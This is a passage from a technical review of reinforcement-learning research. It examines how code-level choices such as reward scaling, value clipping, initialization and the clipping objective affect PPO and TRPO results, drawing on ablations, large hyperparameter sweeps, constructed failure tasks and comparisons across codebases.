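The histograms cover only PPO. To compare it with TRPO, the group built two variants. PPO-M, short for PPO-Minimal, keeps the clipped objective but drops PPO's code-level additions. It trains the value network on plain squared error and uses raw rewards, default initial weights and a fixed learning rate. TRPO+ is TRPO with PPO's additions. Together with standard PPO and TRPO, these variants cover both algorithms with and without the additions.

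They trained at least 80 agents for each entry below. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which they computed by randomly resampling the agents' scores 1,000 times and measuring how much the average varied.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 (3,157 to 3,426) | 2,513 (2,391 to 2,632) | 806 (785 to 827) |
| PPO-M | 2,735 (2,602 to 2,866) | 2,142 (2,008 to 2,279) | 674 (656 to 695) |
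| TRPO | 2,791 (2,709 to 2,873) | 2,043 (1,948 to 2,136) | 586 (576 to 596) |
| TRPO+ | 3,050 (2,976 to 3,126) | 2,466 (2,381 to 2,549) | 1,030 (979 to 1,083) |

PPO's average on Walker2d, taken over 80 agents, is uncertain by about 135 points in either direction. With five agents, the uncertainty would be about four times larger, or 540 points, which is more than PPO's lead over TRPO on that task.

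The PPO implementation in this table seems to be a reasonably faithful copy of OpenAI's. The Baselines repository reports a score of 3,424 on Walker2d, which is just inside the table's interval, and 2,316 on Hopper, which is below the interval.

PPO-M reaches 83% to 85% of PPO's score on all three tasks. It does about as well as TRPO on Walker2d and Hopper, so results on those tasks give no evidence that the clipped objective alone is an improvement.

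Engstrom and colleagues condensed the table into two numbers per task. "Average algorithmic improvement" (AAI) measures the effect of swapping PPO's update for TRPO's, and "average code-level improvement" (ACLI) measures the effect of the additions:

$$\text{AAI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{TRPO+}|,\; |\text{PPO-M} - \text{TRPO}|\}$$

$$\text{ACLI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{PPO-M}|,\; |\text{TRPO+} - \text{TRPO}|\}$$

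Both measures are called averages but are actually maxima. On Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid, the algorithmic figures are 242, 99 and 224, and the code-level figures are 557, 421 and 444. (The rounded scores give 423 for Hopper, not 421.) Averaging the same differences gives 149, 73 and 156 for the algorithm and 408, 397 and 288 for the code. The code-level figure is still larger on every task, by a factor of 1.8 to 5.4.

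### How much of PPO's lead comes from the code

In their abstract, Engstrom and colleagues make the stronger claim that the additions are responsible for "most of PPO's gain in cumulative reward over TRPO". This can be checked against the table, where PPO leads TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. TRPO can be turned into PPO either by adding the code and then swapping the update rule, or by swapping the update rule first, which gives PPO-M, and then adding the code.

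| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's lead over TRPO | 501 | 470 | 220 |
| Gain from the code, added to TRPO | 259 (52%) | 423 (90%) | 444 (202%) |
| Gain from the code, added to PPO-M | 557 (111%) | 371 (79%) | 132 (60%) |
| Average of the two routes | 408 (81%) | 397 (84%) | 288 (131%) |

A share above 100% means that the rest of the switch from TRPO to PPO lowered the score. On Humanoid, adding the code-level optimizations raises TRPO's score from 586 to 1,030, and changing to PPO's clipped update then lowers it by 224 points.

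The code's share is above half on every task, whether the code or the algorithm is changed first, so the claim holds for these averages. But the size of the share depends heavily on that order. The code-level additions improve TRPO more than three times as much as PPO on Humanoid, but improve PPO about twice as much as TRPO on Walker2d. Because the components interact, no single percentage describes what each contributed. The 52% on Walker2d also can't be distinguished from an even split, because the uncertainty in the averages is much larger than the 17-point difference between the code's contribution (259) and the algorithm's (242). The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a claim that is easier to defend, that code-level choices can explain "a large part" of PPO's behavior relative to TRPO.

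Engstrom and colleagues also write that, once the use of the additions is fixed, the core algorithm "does not seem to have a significant impact on reward". Their own intervals contradict this on two of the three tasks:

- **Walker2d.** With the additions, PPO beats TRPO+, and the intervals do not overlap (PPO's starts at 3,157 and TRPO+'s ends at 3,126). Without them, PPO-M and TRPO are indistinguishable.
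- **Hopper.** The intervals overlap both with and without the additions.
- **Humanoid.** PPO-M beats TRPO by 88 points, but TRPO+ beats PPO by 224. Neither pair of intervals overlaps.

The choice of algorithm made a real difference in three of the six comparisons, and the better algorithm was not the same in all three. The data support the conclusion that neither algorithm is consistently better when both have the same kind of code.

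### Why clipping does not enforce a trust region

Engstrom and colleagues show that clipping can't guarantee that the new policy stays near the old one. Their argument starts from the gradient that a single sample contributes:

$$\nabla_\theta L_t = \begin{cases} \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta r_t & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le r_t \le 1+\epsilon, \text{ or if } r_t \hat{A}_t < \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

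(They print the last inequality the wrong way round, which would switch the gradient on in exactly the cases where clipping removes it. Their argument does not depend on that line.)

At the start of each round the new policy is the old policy, so every ratio equals 1, clipping affects no sample, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. The size of the first policy change depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the steepness of the objective, not on ε. If this step moves a ratio from 1 to 1.6 in the direction its advantage favors, the sample's gradient becomes zero, so it doesn't push the ratio back to the clipping limit of 1.2. Adam also keeps moving the weights partly in the direction of earlier gradients.

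Every 25 updates during training on Humanoid, the group recorded the largest probability ratio in the data and the average KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. The largest ratios in PPO and PPO-M were consistently above the limit of 1 + ε, but the average KL divergence stayed within the limit of 0.07 set for TRPO. The measurements looked nearly the same on data that the update had not used.

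These two results are compatible, because the largest ratio depends on a single extreme sample. If a Gaussian policy's mean action shifts slightly while its spread stays the same, the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed over the sampled actions, with mean −KL and standard deviation √(2·KL). If the KL divergence is 0.02 in every state, less than a third of TRPO's limit, that standard deviation is 0.2. The largest of 2,048 samples will typically be about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a ratio of about 1.9. A policy can therefore far exceed the ratio limit in a few samples even if it has barely moved on average. The measurements show that clipping does not bound the ratios, without showing that PPO's updates are too large.

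The additions changed how far the policy moved during training. In PPO-M the KL divergence rose throughout training, while in full PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Annealing the learning rate would produce such a fall because it shrinks the step size toward zero, but Engstrom and colleagues did not test annealing separately here. They suggest that PPO's known sensitivity to its learning rate arises because the optimizer, rather than the objective, determines how far the policy moves. If so, the optimizer's settings enforce the trust region.

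### PPO without clipping

PPO may not need clipping if clipping doesn't enforce the limit. To test this, the group built PPO-NoClip, which keeps the probability ratio and the code-level additions but sets ε to 10³², so no ratio is ever clipped.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 (3,157 to 3,426) | 2,513 (2,391 to 2,632) | 806 (785 to 827) |
| PPO-NoClip | 2,867 (2,701 to 3,024) | 2,371 (2,316 to 2,424) | 831 (798 to 869) |
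| PPO-M | 2,735 (2,602 to 2,866) | 2,142 (2,008 to 2,279) | 674 (656 to 695) |

PPO-NoClip has the additions but no clipping, and PPO-M has the reverse. PPO-NoClip scores higher on all three tasks, although the difference on Walker2d is within the noise. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that PPO can perform well without clipping and that the unclipped version "often matches" standard PPO. It matches standard PPO on Hopper and Humanoid, where the intervals overlap, but scores 425 points (13%) lower on Walker2d.

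Later summaries have dropped this exception. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), PPO without clipping performs "indistinguishably" from the full algorithm, and TRPO with the same additions (TRPO+) matches PPO. The Walker2d result contradicts the first claim. TRPO+ matched PPO only on Hopper, and did worse on Walker2d and much better on Humanoid.

The group's search chose policy learning rates for PPO-NoClip of 0.0000725 on Walker2d, 0.00006 on Hopper and 0.00002 on Humanoid, five to seven and a half times smaller than in their PPO. This suggests that without clipping, the program has to limit its updates by taking smaller steps. The difference may also help explain the very bad score of −0.39 that Schulman and colleagues reported for the unclipped objective. They list a single learning rate of 0.0003 for the robot tasks, which suits clipping but is 4 to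 15 times larger than the rates that worked here without it. However, HalfCheetah alone pulled that score below zero, and Engstrom and colleagues did not test it. Clipping may matter less for the best achievable score than for letting PPO use a large learning rate, which helps anyone who can't run a search.

### Unequal tuning and other weaknesses

The most serious problem with these comparisons is unequal tuning. For PPO, the group took the additions and their settings from OpenAI's code and searched only over the value network's learning rate, the clipping range and the learning-rate schedule. For TRPO+ and PPO-NoClip, it also searched over the additions themselves, because nobody had published a good configuration. A wider search tends to find a higher score, so the comparisons favor the two modified algorithms.

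On Humanoid, for example, the search gave TRPO+ a GAE λ of 0.85, whereas PPO, PPO-M and TRPO all used 0.95. Because λ is part of the published method and not one of the nine additions, some of the 444 points that TRPO+ gained over TRPO may have come from a better λ. The settings for PPO-NoClip vary even more between tasks, with rewards clipped at 30 on Walker2d, 10 on Humanoid and 2.5 on Hopper. Engstrom and colleagues point out that PPO-NoClip is PPO with one particular choice of ε, so an equally wide search over PPO could only match or beat it.

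This bias affects some results more than others. PPO beat both TRPO+ and PPO-NoClip on Walker2d despite its narrower search, so the benefit of clipping on that task is probably real. TRPO+'s win on Humanoid is less certain. In the two-way split, the gain from adding the code to TRPO is probably overestimated. The gain from adding it to PPO-M is less affected, because neither PPO-M nor PPO had a search over the additions. Measured that way, the code accounts for 111%, 79% and 60% of PPO's lead, so the bias does not overturn the claim that the code explains most of the gain.

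TRPO+ also has a KL limit that changes during training, which OpenAI's PPO does not. The group added this as an equivalent of learning-rate annealing, because TRPO has no policy learning rate to anneal. Without a substitute of this kind, TRPO+ would have lacked one of the three additions that mattered most. But the substitute means that TRPO+ is not simply "TRPO with PPO's code", and the experiment cannot separate the new schedule's effect from the rest. PPO may also have been missing an addition, gradient clipping. The settings list its clipping threshold as −1, which can't be a maximum length and presumably means that clipping was off, whereas OpenAI's code clips at 0.5.

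The group tested only three simulated robots and no Atari games, which is a narrow test. The Humanoid scores are also low. The task gives 5 points for every step the robot stays upright, and an episode can last 1,000 steps, so even with TRPO+, which scored 1,030, the robot typically fell after about 200 steps. These results cover the early part of learning, and the ranking could change with longer training.

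The group's own first implementation of PPO and TRPO also had a bug. The acknowledgements credit Chloe Hsu, who later published a study of PPO's design choices, with finding it, but do not describe the bug or its effect on earlier results.

Some of those earlier results appeared in the same group's *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), which compares how these algorithms behave with the theory behind them. The group found that the objective PPO and TRPO maximize often doesn't match the true reward, and that the value network fails to learn the true value function. The first version of the paper also included an early form of the ablation, run with three seeds on only the Humanoid task. In that version, the group reported that PPO-M did not keep the average KL divergence small, but in 2020 they reported that it did. The 2018 version also uses a minimum in the value-clipping loss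 where the 2020 paper uses a maximum. When a prediction has left the clipping range but is still short of its target, the minimum lets it keep moving, while the maximum stops it. Anyone who copied the 2018 formula would have trained the value network differently from OpenAI.

### An explanation based on the value network

Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) repeated the ratio measurement on Hopper in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* and got the same result. Standard PPO, with ten passes over each batch of data, consistently exceeded the ratio limit. Single-pass PPO and the ordinary ("vanilla") policy gradient both stayed within it but learned worse policies. Standard PPO's better performance on this task therefore did not come from staying inside the trust region.

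Wang and colleagues propose that PPO outperforms the ordinary policy gradient because it trains its value network more. The ordinary policy gradient takes one gradient step per batch for both networks. With 2,048 samples, minibatches of 64 and ten passes, PPO takes 320 steps. TRPO trains its value network in a separate loop, and the number of steps in that loop varies between implementations. The paper lists 5 steps per round in OpenAI's Baselines, 10 in Stable Baselines3, 20 in the Tianshou library and 80 in Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching code.

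Their theoretical argument is that the true value of a policy can change sharply after a small change in its weights, while a value network's predictions change only in proportion to its own updates. If β₁ and β₂ are the learning rates of the policy and the value network, the number of value steps per policy step must satisfy

$$K_V \ge \frac{K_1\, \beta_1^{\alpha}}{K_2\, \beta_2}$$

where K₁ and K₂ are constants and α is below 1 when the simulated body moves chaotically. With α = 0.5, both constants equal to 1 and both learning rates at 0.0001, the value network needs 100 steps for each policy step. Nobody knows the constants for a real task, so the formula gives a reason to train the value network more but not a usable number.

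Wang and colleagues kept the ordinary policy gradient at one policy step per batch and varied only the number of value steps. Performance improved as the number increased and leveled off at around 50. At that point the ordinary policy gradient, which uses no probability ratio or clipping, was comparable to PPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d and better on Ant and Humanoid. They still consider clipping useful because it lets a program take many steps on one batch, which trains the value network, without changing the policy too much.

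This explanation fits the gap between PPO and the ordinary policy gradient better than the gap Engstrom and colleagues studied. All of their algorithms, including TRPO, trained the value network with ten passes over the data, so the number of passes cannot account for the differences between them.

The two groups disagree on reward scaling. Wang and colleagues found that it helped the ordinary policy gradient when the value network took 1 or 10 steps per batch but made no significant difference at 100 steps, and they report the same for PPO. Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO needed it to reach its best scores. Value clipping might explain the disagreement. Half of the 16 versions that Engstrom and colleagues tested used it, and in those versions large unscaled rewards would slow the value network's learning. Wang and colleagues do not list value clipping among their settings. Neither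 group tested this explanation.

Wang and colleagues also left several of the additions out of their PPO baseline, switching off reward scaling, advantage normalization and learning-rate annealing. On four of the five tasks, they gave the ordinary policy gradient a higher learning rate than PPO (0.0007 against 0.0003). Their PPO averaged 2,528 on Walker2d and 1,965 on Hopper after five million steps, with five seeds per task. Both scores are lower than those of PPO-M, the stripped-down version in the earlier study, although the two studies may have used different versions of the tasks. They also report that PPO did much better on Ant and Humanoid with larger minibatches and two passes over the data instead of ten. Their results show that a well-trained value network makes the ordinary policy gradient competitive with a plain PPO, but not that it would beat PPO with all the additions in OpenAI's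 code.

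## Large sweeps over design choices in PPO

In a sweep, researchers train thousands of agents, each with random settings for many choices at once, rather than testing every combination as Engstrom and colleagues did for four choices. For each choice, the researchers then count how often each setting appears among the best runs, whatever the other settings were.

An ablation and a sweep can disagree about a choice even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a lab wants to know whether an invented trick, X, helps PPO. Its average scores at four learning rates would be:

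| Learning rate | Without X | With X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 0.0003 (default) | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.003 | 400 | 200 |

An ablation at the default learning rate shows that design choice X adds 400 points. In a sweep of 800 runs, about 100 use each combination of settings. The best 5% are 40 runs, and unless the scores are very noisy, all 40 come from the combination that averages 3,000 points, which doesn't include X. X is therefore worth using at the default learning rate, as the ablation suggests, but not when the learning rate is tuned, as the sweep suggests.

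### How the Google sweep worked

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google wrote a single program with more than 50 design choices as options, and trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. (The study appeared at ICLR 2021 as *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?*) When they set every option as in Baselines, the program's scores were similar to those in the 2017 PPO paper.

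Randomizing all the choices at once did not work, because a single bad setting can prevent an agent from learning anything. The group therefore sorted the choices into eight themes, such as network architecture or optimizers, and varied one theme at a time while keeping everything else close to the Baselines settings. Every theme also included Adam's learning rate, since it probably interacts with many other choices. For each theme and robot, the group drew 2,000 or 4,000 random configurations and trained three agents on each. A theme with 2,000 configurations therefore required 30,000 agents across the five robots.

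Every 100,000 steps, the program froze the policy and averaged its return over 100 episodes. An agent's score was the mean of these averages over the whole run, which favored agents that learned quickly. A configuration's score was the median score of its three agents. Andrychowicz and colleagues then judged each setting in two ways.

- **95th percentile.** They took all the configurations with a given setting and found the score that only 5% of them beat. This is roughly what a researcher can expect after trying about 20 random configurations of the other choices in the theme.
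- **Share of the best runs.** They took the best 5% of all configurations and counted how often each setting occurred. If a choice has five settings, each occurs in about 20% of all configurations. A setting that made up 60% of the best ones would probably be a good choice.

### What the sweep favored on robots

Andrychowicz and colleagues were most surprised by how much the agent's behavior before training affected its score. Shrinking the weights of the policy's last layer, as Baselines does, raised the score on Humanoid by 66% on its own. Scores also depended strongly on the initial standard deviation of the actions. A value of 0.5 worked best on every robot except Hopper, while Baselines starts at 1. The group advises making the last policy layer's weights 100 times smaller and tuning the initial standard deviation.

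The initialization scheme for the remaining weights hardly mattered. Two common schemes, both named after He, did worse, and the others, including orthogonal initialization, performed about the same. The gain that Engstrom and colleagues found from OpenAI's initialization may therefore have come from the small last layer rather than the orthogonal matrices.

**Observation normalization** was crucial on every robot except Hopper, and the group advises always using it. The group found little evidence that clipping the normalized observations helps.

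**Value clipping** lowered performance at every range tested from 0.001 to 1, so a badly chosen range is unlikely to be the cause, and the group advises against using it. Programmers still use it. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) lists it as on by default, following example code from the OpenSpiel library, and *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) uses a range of 0.2 for its PPO baseline on simulated robots.

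**Advantage normalization** made little difference, but the sweep tested it without an entropy bonus. According to *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one claimed benefit of normalizing advantages is that the same entropy bonus weight then works for many tasks, which could not have shown up in this sweep.

**Learning-rate annealing** raised the score on four of five robots, but it made much difference only on Ant, where the gain was 15%. The group considers it "of secondary importance", whereas Engstrom and colleagues found it necessary for the highest rewards. Annealing should help mostly near the end of training, when the steps are small. Engstrom and colleagues measured final rewards, but the group averaged over the whole run, which dilutes a late gain.

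Adam worked well at a learning rate of 0.0003 on all five robots, and worked better with momentum (0.9) than without. Varying its epsilon from 1e-9 to 1e-4 made no difference, so overlooking the unusual epsilon in OpenAI's code probably doesn't hurt performance on these tasks.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* misreports these results by attributing most of the variance to observation normalization, orthogonal initialization and annealing. Only observation normalization was among the sweep's important choices. The survey also calls the handling of time limits the most consequential implementation detail, but Andrychowicz and colleagues found no effect from it. Their episodes could last 1,000 steps, so a time limit directly affects at most one step in 1,000. Mishandling time limits could matter much more on tasks with short limits.

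The group also compared PPO's clipped objective with five others, including the ordinary policy gradient. PPO did best on four robots and was among the best on HalfCheetah. The comparison didn't include TRPO, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that neither PPO nor TRPO is consistently better when both have similar code. The group's other recommendations include a clipping range of about 0.25 as a starting point, a GAE λ of 0.9, separate policy and value networks, and recomputing the advantages before each pass over the data. Baselines computes them only once per round.

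All of these results depend on the settings the group held fixed. By default, 256 simulated robots shared the 2,048 steps of each round, so each robot contributed only 8 consecutive steps. In OpenAI's preset, one robot runs for all 2,048. With 8-step fragments, the advantage estimates depend heavily on the value network's predictions, so the findings about the value network may not hold for longer fragments. The group also found that performance fell sharply on some robots as the number of parallel simulations increased.

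The fixed settings also included value clipping and a running normalization of the value network's targets, both of which hurt performance on Walker2d in the sweep. The 95th percentile score on Walker2d was 565 in the comparison of objectives, which kept both settings, and 1,564 in the normalization theme, where the researchers switched off value clipping and about half the configurations left the targets unnormalized. The themes differ in other ways too, but PPO and the objectives it beat on Walker2d evidently all produced weak agents.

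### Small tasks on which standard PPO fails

A sweep can only rank settings on the tasks it includes. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) instead built three single-state problems on which PPO fails with its usual settings. In each, the agent only has to learn which action gives the highest reward.

The action is a number, and the reward is 1 for actions between −1.0 and −0.8 and zero elsewhere, plus noise. The policy finds the rewarded interval and narrows its bell curve around it, but after about ten rounds it drifts away and the reward collapses.

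The cause is the policy's Gaussian distribution. The gradient that moves its mean is proportional to (*a* − μ)/σ², where *a* is the action, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation. For an action two standard deviations from the mean, this equals 2 when σ is 1 and 40 when σ is 0.05. So as σ shrinks, a single unusual action can move the mean further. Clipping does not prevent or reverse such a jump. Once the policy has left the interval, its rewards are only noise.

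In a test with 100 discrete actions, one action gives a reward of 1, half give nothing and the rest give 0.5. Clipped PPO settled on a mediocre action in about half the runs. Each minibatch has 32 samples, so a policy that starts out uniform leaves the best action out of about 72% of minibatches, and the gradient then raises the probabilities of the mediocre actions. Clipping also limits how much the agent can favor the best action when it does appear, because the objective stops rewarding an increase in any action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal update multiplies each action's probability by e^(A/β), up to a common factor, where A is the action's advantage. The best action's advantage is 0.5 higher than a mediocre action's, so with β = 1 its probability relative to a mediocre action's grows by a factor of 1.65 per round.

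The reward has a low peak near +1 and a higher one near −2. The policy starts as a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so it draws most of its early samples near the low peak and converges there.

Hsu and colleagues tested two fixes. The first replaces clipping with a KL penalty, which the 2017 PPO paper had tried and found slightly worse on robot tasks. It solved the narrow-reward problem and the 100-action problem. With 1,000 actions, it found the best one in only about 30% of runs, compared with less than 10% for clipping. The second fix replaces the bell curve with a Beta distribution, which covers a bounded interval and can start out almost uniform. It solved both continuous-action problems. On eight standard robot tasks, with ten runs per setting, it did about as well as the bell curve or better, and it doubled the reward on Humanoid.

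Hsu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 in the constructed problems, more than 300 times the usual 0.0003, to make the failures appear within a few rounds. Lowering it to 0.001 in the 100-action problem reduced clipping's failures to 15% of runs, while a KL penalty succeeded in all 20 runs. The failures are therefore not just a product of the 0.1 learning rate, but their frequency on ordinary tasks is unknown. Standard benchmarks don't reveal them because Gym's robot tasks have action limits and mostly smooth rewards with one peak, and Atari games have at most 18 actions.

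With Beta policies, the KL penalty matched or outperformed clipping on most robots, with Humanoid the main exception. The sweep by Andrychowicz and colleagues could not have found this because it added KL penalties only on top of the clipped objective and always used Gaussian policies.

### Rewards on very different scales

Hsu and colleagues agree with Engstrom and colleagues that reward scaling is critical. It more than doubled the average reward on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper. However, they found that multiplying every reward by a constant worked as well as OpenAI's running statistics, which may be unnecessary if someone is willing to find the constant.

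These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that reward scaling made no significant difference once the value network had enough training. One possible reason is that Hsu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for the value network, 15 times smaller than the policy's, and a value network that learns slowly needs small targets. This explanation would also fit the guess by Andrychowicz and colleagues that the scale of the value targets matters because it changes how fast the network fits them. In their sweep, normalizing the targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid and helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d.

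Atari is a harder test, because the highest possible score ranges from 10 in Surround to 89 million in VideoPinball. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, tested whether PPO could cope with this range by borrowing from another algorithm. DreamerV3, which *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced, learns a model of its environment and uses the same settings on very different tasks. Sullivan and colleagues moved five of its techniques into PPO:

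- **Symlog predictions** train the value network on sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1) instead of x. This turns 10 into 2.4 and 89 million into 18.3.
- **Twohot encoding** replaces the value network's single output with probabilities over 255 fixed levels. With neighboring levels at 0 and 10, a target of 3 becomes 70% on the lower and 30% on the upper.
- **Percentile scaling** divides the advantages by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns.
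- **A critic regularizer** pulls the value network's predictions toward those of a slowly moving average of its own weights.
- **Unimix** mixes 1% of random choice into the policy, so no action's probability reaches zero.

They ran the experiments on 57 Atari games with three seeds each, and on 35 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies, with five seeds each. With the usual reward clipping on Atari, PPO performed about the same with and without the five techniques. Without reward clipping, the techniques recovered most of the performance that ordinary PPO lost, but clipping rewards to their sign still worked slightly better. On the Control Suite, where rewards are already well scaled, the techniques made PPO worse.

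Sullivan and colleagues also added each technique to plain PPO separately, and then removed each from the full set. On the Control Suite, adding symlog alone hurt performance, but so did removing it from the full set. Removing it may have hurt because of twohot encoding, whose 255 levels only have to cover −20 to 20 with symlog. Without symlog, the researchers spread the levels from −1,000 to 1,000, about 8 apart. The discounted returns on these tasks are probably below 100, so the network would use only about 13 of the levels. On unclipped Atari rewards, symlog was by far the most useful of the five techniques, and twohot encoding appeared to be harmful even in combination with symlog.

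The default settings suited the PPO baseline and could have put the techniques at a disadvantage. To check for this, Sullivan and colleagues switched on all the techniques and searched over the learning rate and the weights of the entropy bonus and value loss, but found no improvement.

### Agreement and conflict between the studies

| Choice | Engstrom and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues | Sullivan and colleagues |
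|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value clipping | No clear effect | Hurt | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reward scaling | Helped | Not tested | Helped; a constant worked as well | Not tested |
| Reward clipping | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Helped on Atari |
| Rescaled value targets | Not tested | Helped on four robots, hurt Walker2d | Not tested | Symlog helped on unclipped Atari, hurt elsewhere |
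| Small last policy layer | Helped, together with orthogonal weights | Helped | Not tested | Not tested |
| Observation normalization | Not tested alone | Helped, except on Hopper | Not tested | Not tested |
| Advantage normalization | Not tested alone | No clear effect | Helped on some robots, hurt others | Not tested |
| Learning-rate annealing | Helped | Helped slightly | Not tested | Not tested |
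| Adam epsilon | Not tested | No clear effect | Not tested | Not tested |
| Clipped objective | Helped on one of three robots, against no clipping | Helped, against five other objectives | No clear effect on most robots, hurt on constructed tasks, against a KL penalty | Not tested |

No study in the table found a benefit from value clipping, and both studies that tested reward scaling found that it helped. Results for advantage normalization are the least consistent, although nearly every PPO implementation includes it. Hsu and colleagues point out that dividing advantages by their standard deviation changes the effective step size during training, and that the standard deviation shrinks on some robots and grows on others. This could explain why normalization helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

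### Beyond simulated robots

Most of this evidence comes from a few simulated robots, and later work gives reasons to doubt that the settings carry over to other tasks. *CRAX* (2026) includes a sweep of PPO variants on tasks in which an agent must collect reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. On a pushing task, lowering the clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward from 25–34 to 81–82, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues had found 0.2 and 0.3 reasonable on all their robots. This sweep varied one setting at a time with three seeds, so it may have missed interactions, but a roughly threefold difference is hard to attribute to noise.

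A field's usual settings can also work poorly in that field. *CaRL* (2025) replaced the usual PPO settings for CARLA, a driving simulator, with those used for Atari games. Training time fell from 32 hours to 22, and the driving score rose by 11 points to 33. With the usual CARLA settings, PPO took 960 gradient steps on each round of data, 60 times as many as with the Atari settings.

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran a sweep of comparable size over algorithms that, unlike PPO, learn from fixed datasets. Across 114 datasets, no algorithm was best overall, and different selections of datasets produced conflicting rankings. On the 49 datasets where the group compared its models with published settings, tuning alone moved IQL ahead of BCQ. Since rankings can change with the choice of test problems, five robots are a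 small basis for ranking PPO settings in general.

Some of the robot advice has no equivalent in language models. A language model's observations are tokens, so there is nothing to normalize. Its policy starts as the SFT model, and shrinking the last layer's weights 100-fold would destroy most of what that model had learned. The 100-action failure doesn't transfer directly either, because although a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, the SFT model already strongly prefers a few of them.

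Other advice transfers badly to language models. Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend starting with a discount of 0.99 and a λ of 0.9, but *Turn-PPO* (2025), which studies language models that act over several turns, states that both must be 1 when each token counts as an action. One likely reason is that a discount of 0.99 reduces a reward that arrives only at the end of a 500-token answer to 0.7% of its size at the first token. A λ of 0.9 also gives a prediction error 100 tokens later a weight of less than 0.003%, so updates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the value network's estimates.

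Advantage normalization may be harmful in PPO for language models. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) removed it and got comparable reward in training and better results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition the model had not trained on. As the policy improves, its advantages should shrink toward zero, and so should its updates. Normalization divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which also shrinks, so the model keeps making large updates after it has almost fit the training problems. The robot sweep would not have revealed this because it scored agents on the same tasks they trained on.

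Searches over PPO settings for language models have also been much smaller. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested all 16 combinations of four learning rates and four penalties for answers that never end, and reports that PPO was very sensitive to its settings. Even the best combination gave poor results, which the paper attributes partly to the penalty, a setting that robot tasks don't need. Its PPO implementation also clipped the value function with a range of 0.2, contrary to the advice from the much larger robot sweep.

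## Matching PPO line by line, and comparing codebases that claim to implement it

Ablations and sweeps change settings within a single codebase. Most researchers who need PPO or TRPO as a baseline download an existing implementation, and these implementations differ in more ways than any one study has tested. Some researchers have therefore run several codebases on the same tasks. Others have rebuilt PPO to match OpenAI's implementation choice by choice, then compared the learning curves of the two.

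### The same algorithm in three codebases

Henderson and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They ran TRPO using its inventors' released code, OpenAI's Baselines, and rllab, a research library. They also ran DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), another algorithm for continuous actions, using Baselines, rllab and its extension rllab++. Each entry below gives the average and standard error across five seeds after two million steps.

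| Algorithm and codebase | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| TRPO, Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |
| TRPO, rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| DDPG, Baselines | 1,632 ± 459 | 4,198 ± 606 |
| DDPG, rllab++ | 593 ± 155 | 2,771 ± 535 |
| DDPG, rllab | 749 ± 271 | 1,573 ± 385 |

The original TRPO code and Baselines get indistinguishable scores on Hopper, but on HalfCheetah the original code scores more than nine times as high. That gap is about six standard errors, so chance variation across five seeds is unlikely to explain it.

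Henderson and colleagues tried to hold the settings constant but could not do so completely. The rllab version of TRPO offered only a linear value function, while the original code and Baselines used neural networks. The three programs also trained the value function with different optimizers, and for the learning curves, rllab and the original code used 20,000 steps per batch while Baselines used 5,000. The table therefore measures the overall effect of choosing a codebase, including the effect of any settings a researcher can't change in it.

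How much PPO improved on TRPO on HalfCheetah depends on which TRPO implementation it is compared with. Henderson and colleagues identify the Baselines version as the one Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with in 2017. In Henderson's runs, PPO scored 2,201 ± 323, almost 11 times the Baselines TRPO score of 205. Its lead over the original TRPO code was 262 points, less than one standard error of the difference. I would not rely on the 205, though, since the same Baselines program averaged 1,255 on HalfCheetah in another experiment in the paper. PPO would still lead that score by a wide margin.

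Rerunning the same library also gave different results. The published TRPO scores for rllab were 1,183 on Hopper and 1,914 on HalfCheetah, but when Henderson's group ran rllab for the same 500 iterations, they got 2,021 and 3,576. Baselines scored 2,965 and 1,046, which was higher than their rllab result on Hopper but less than a third of it on HalfCheetah.

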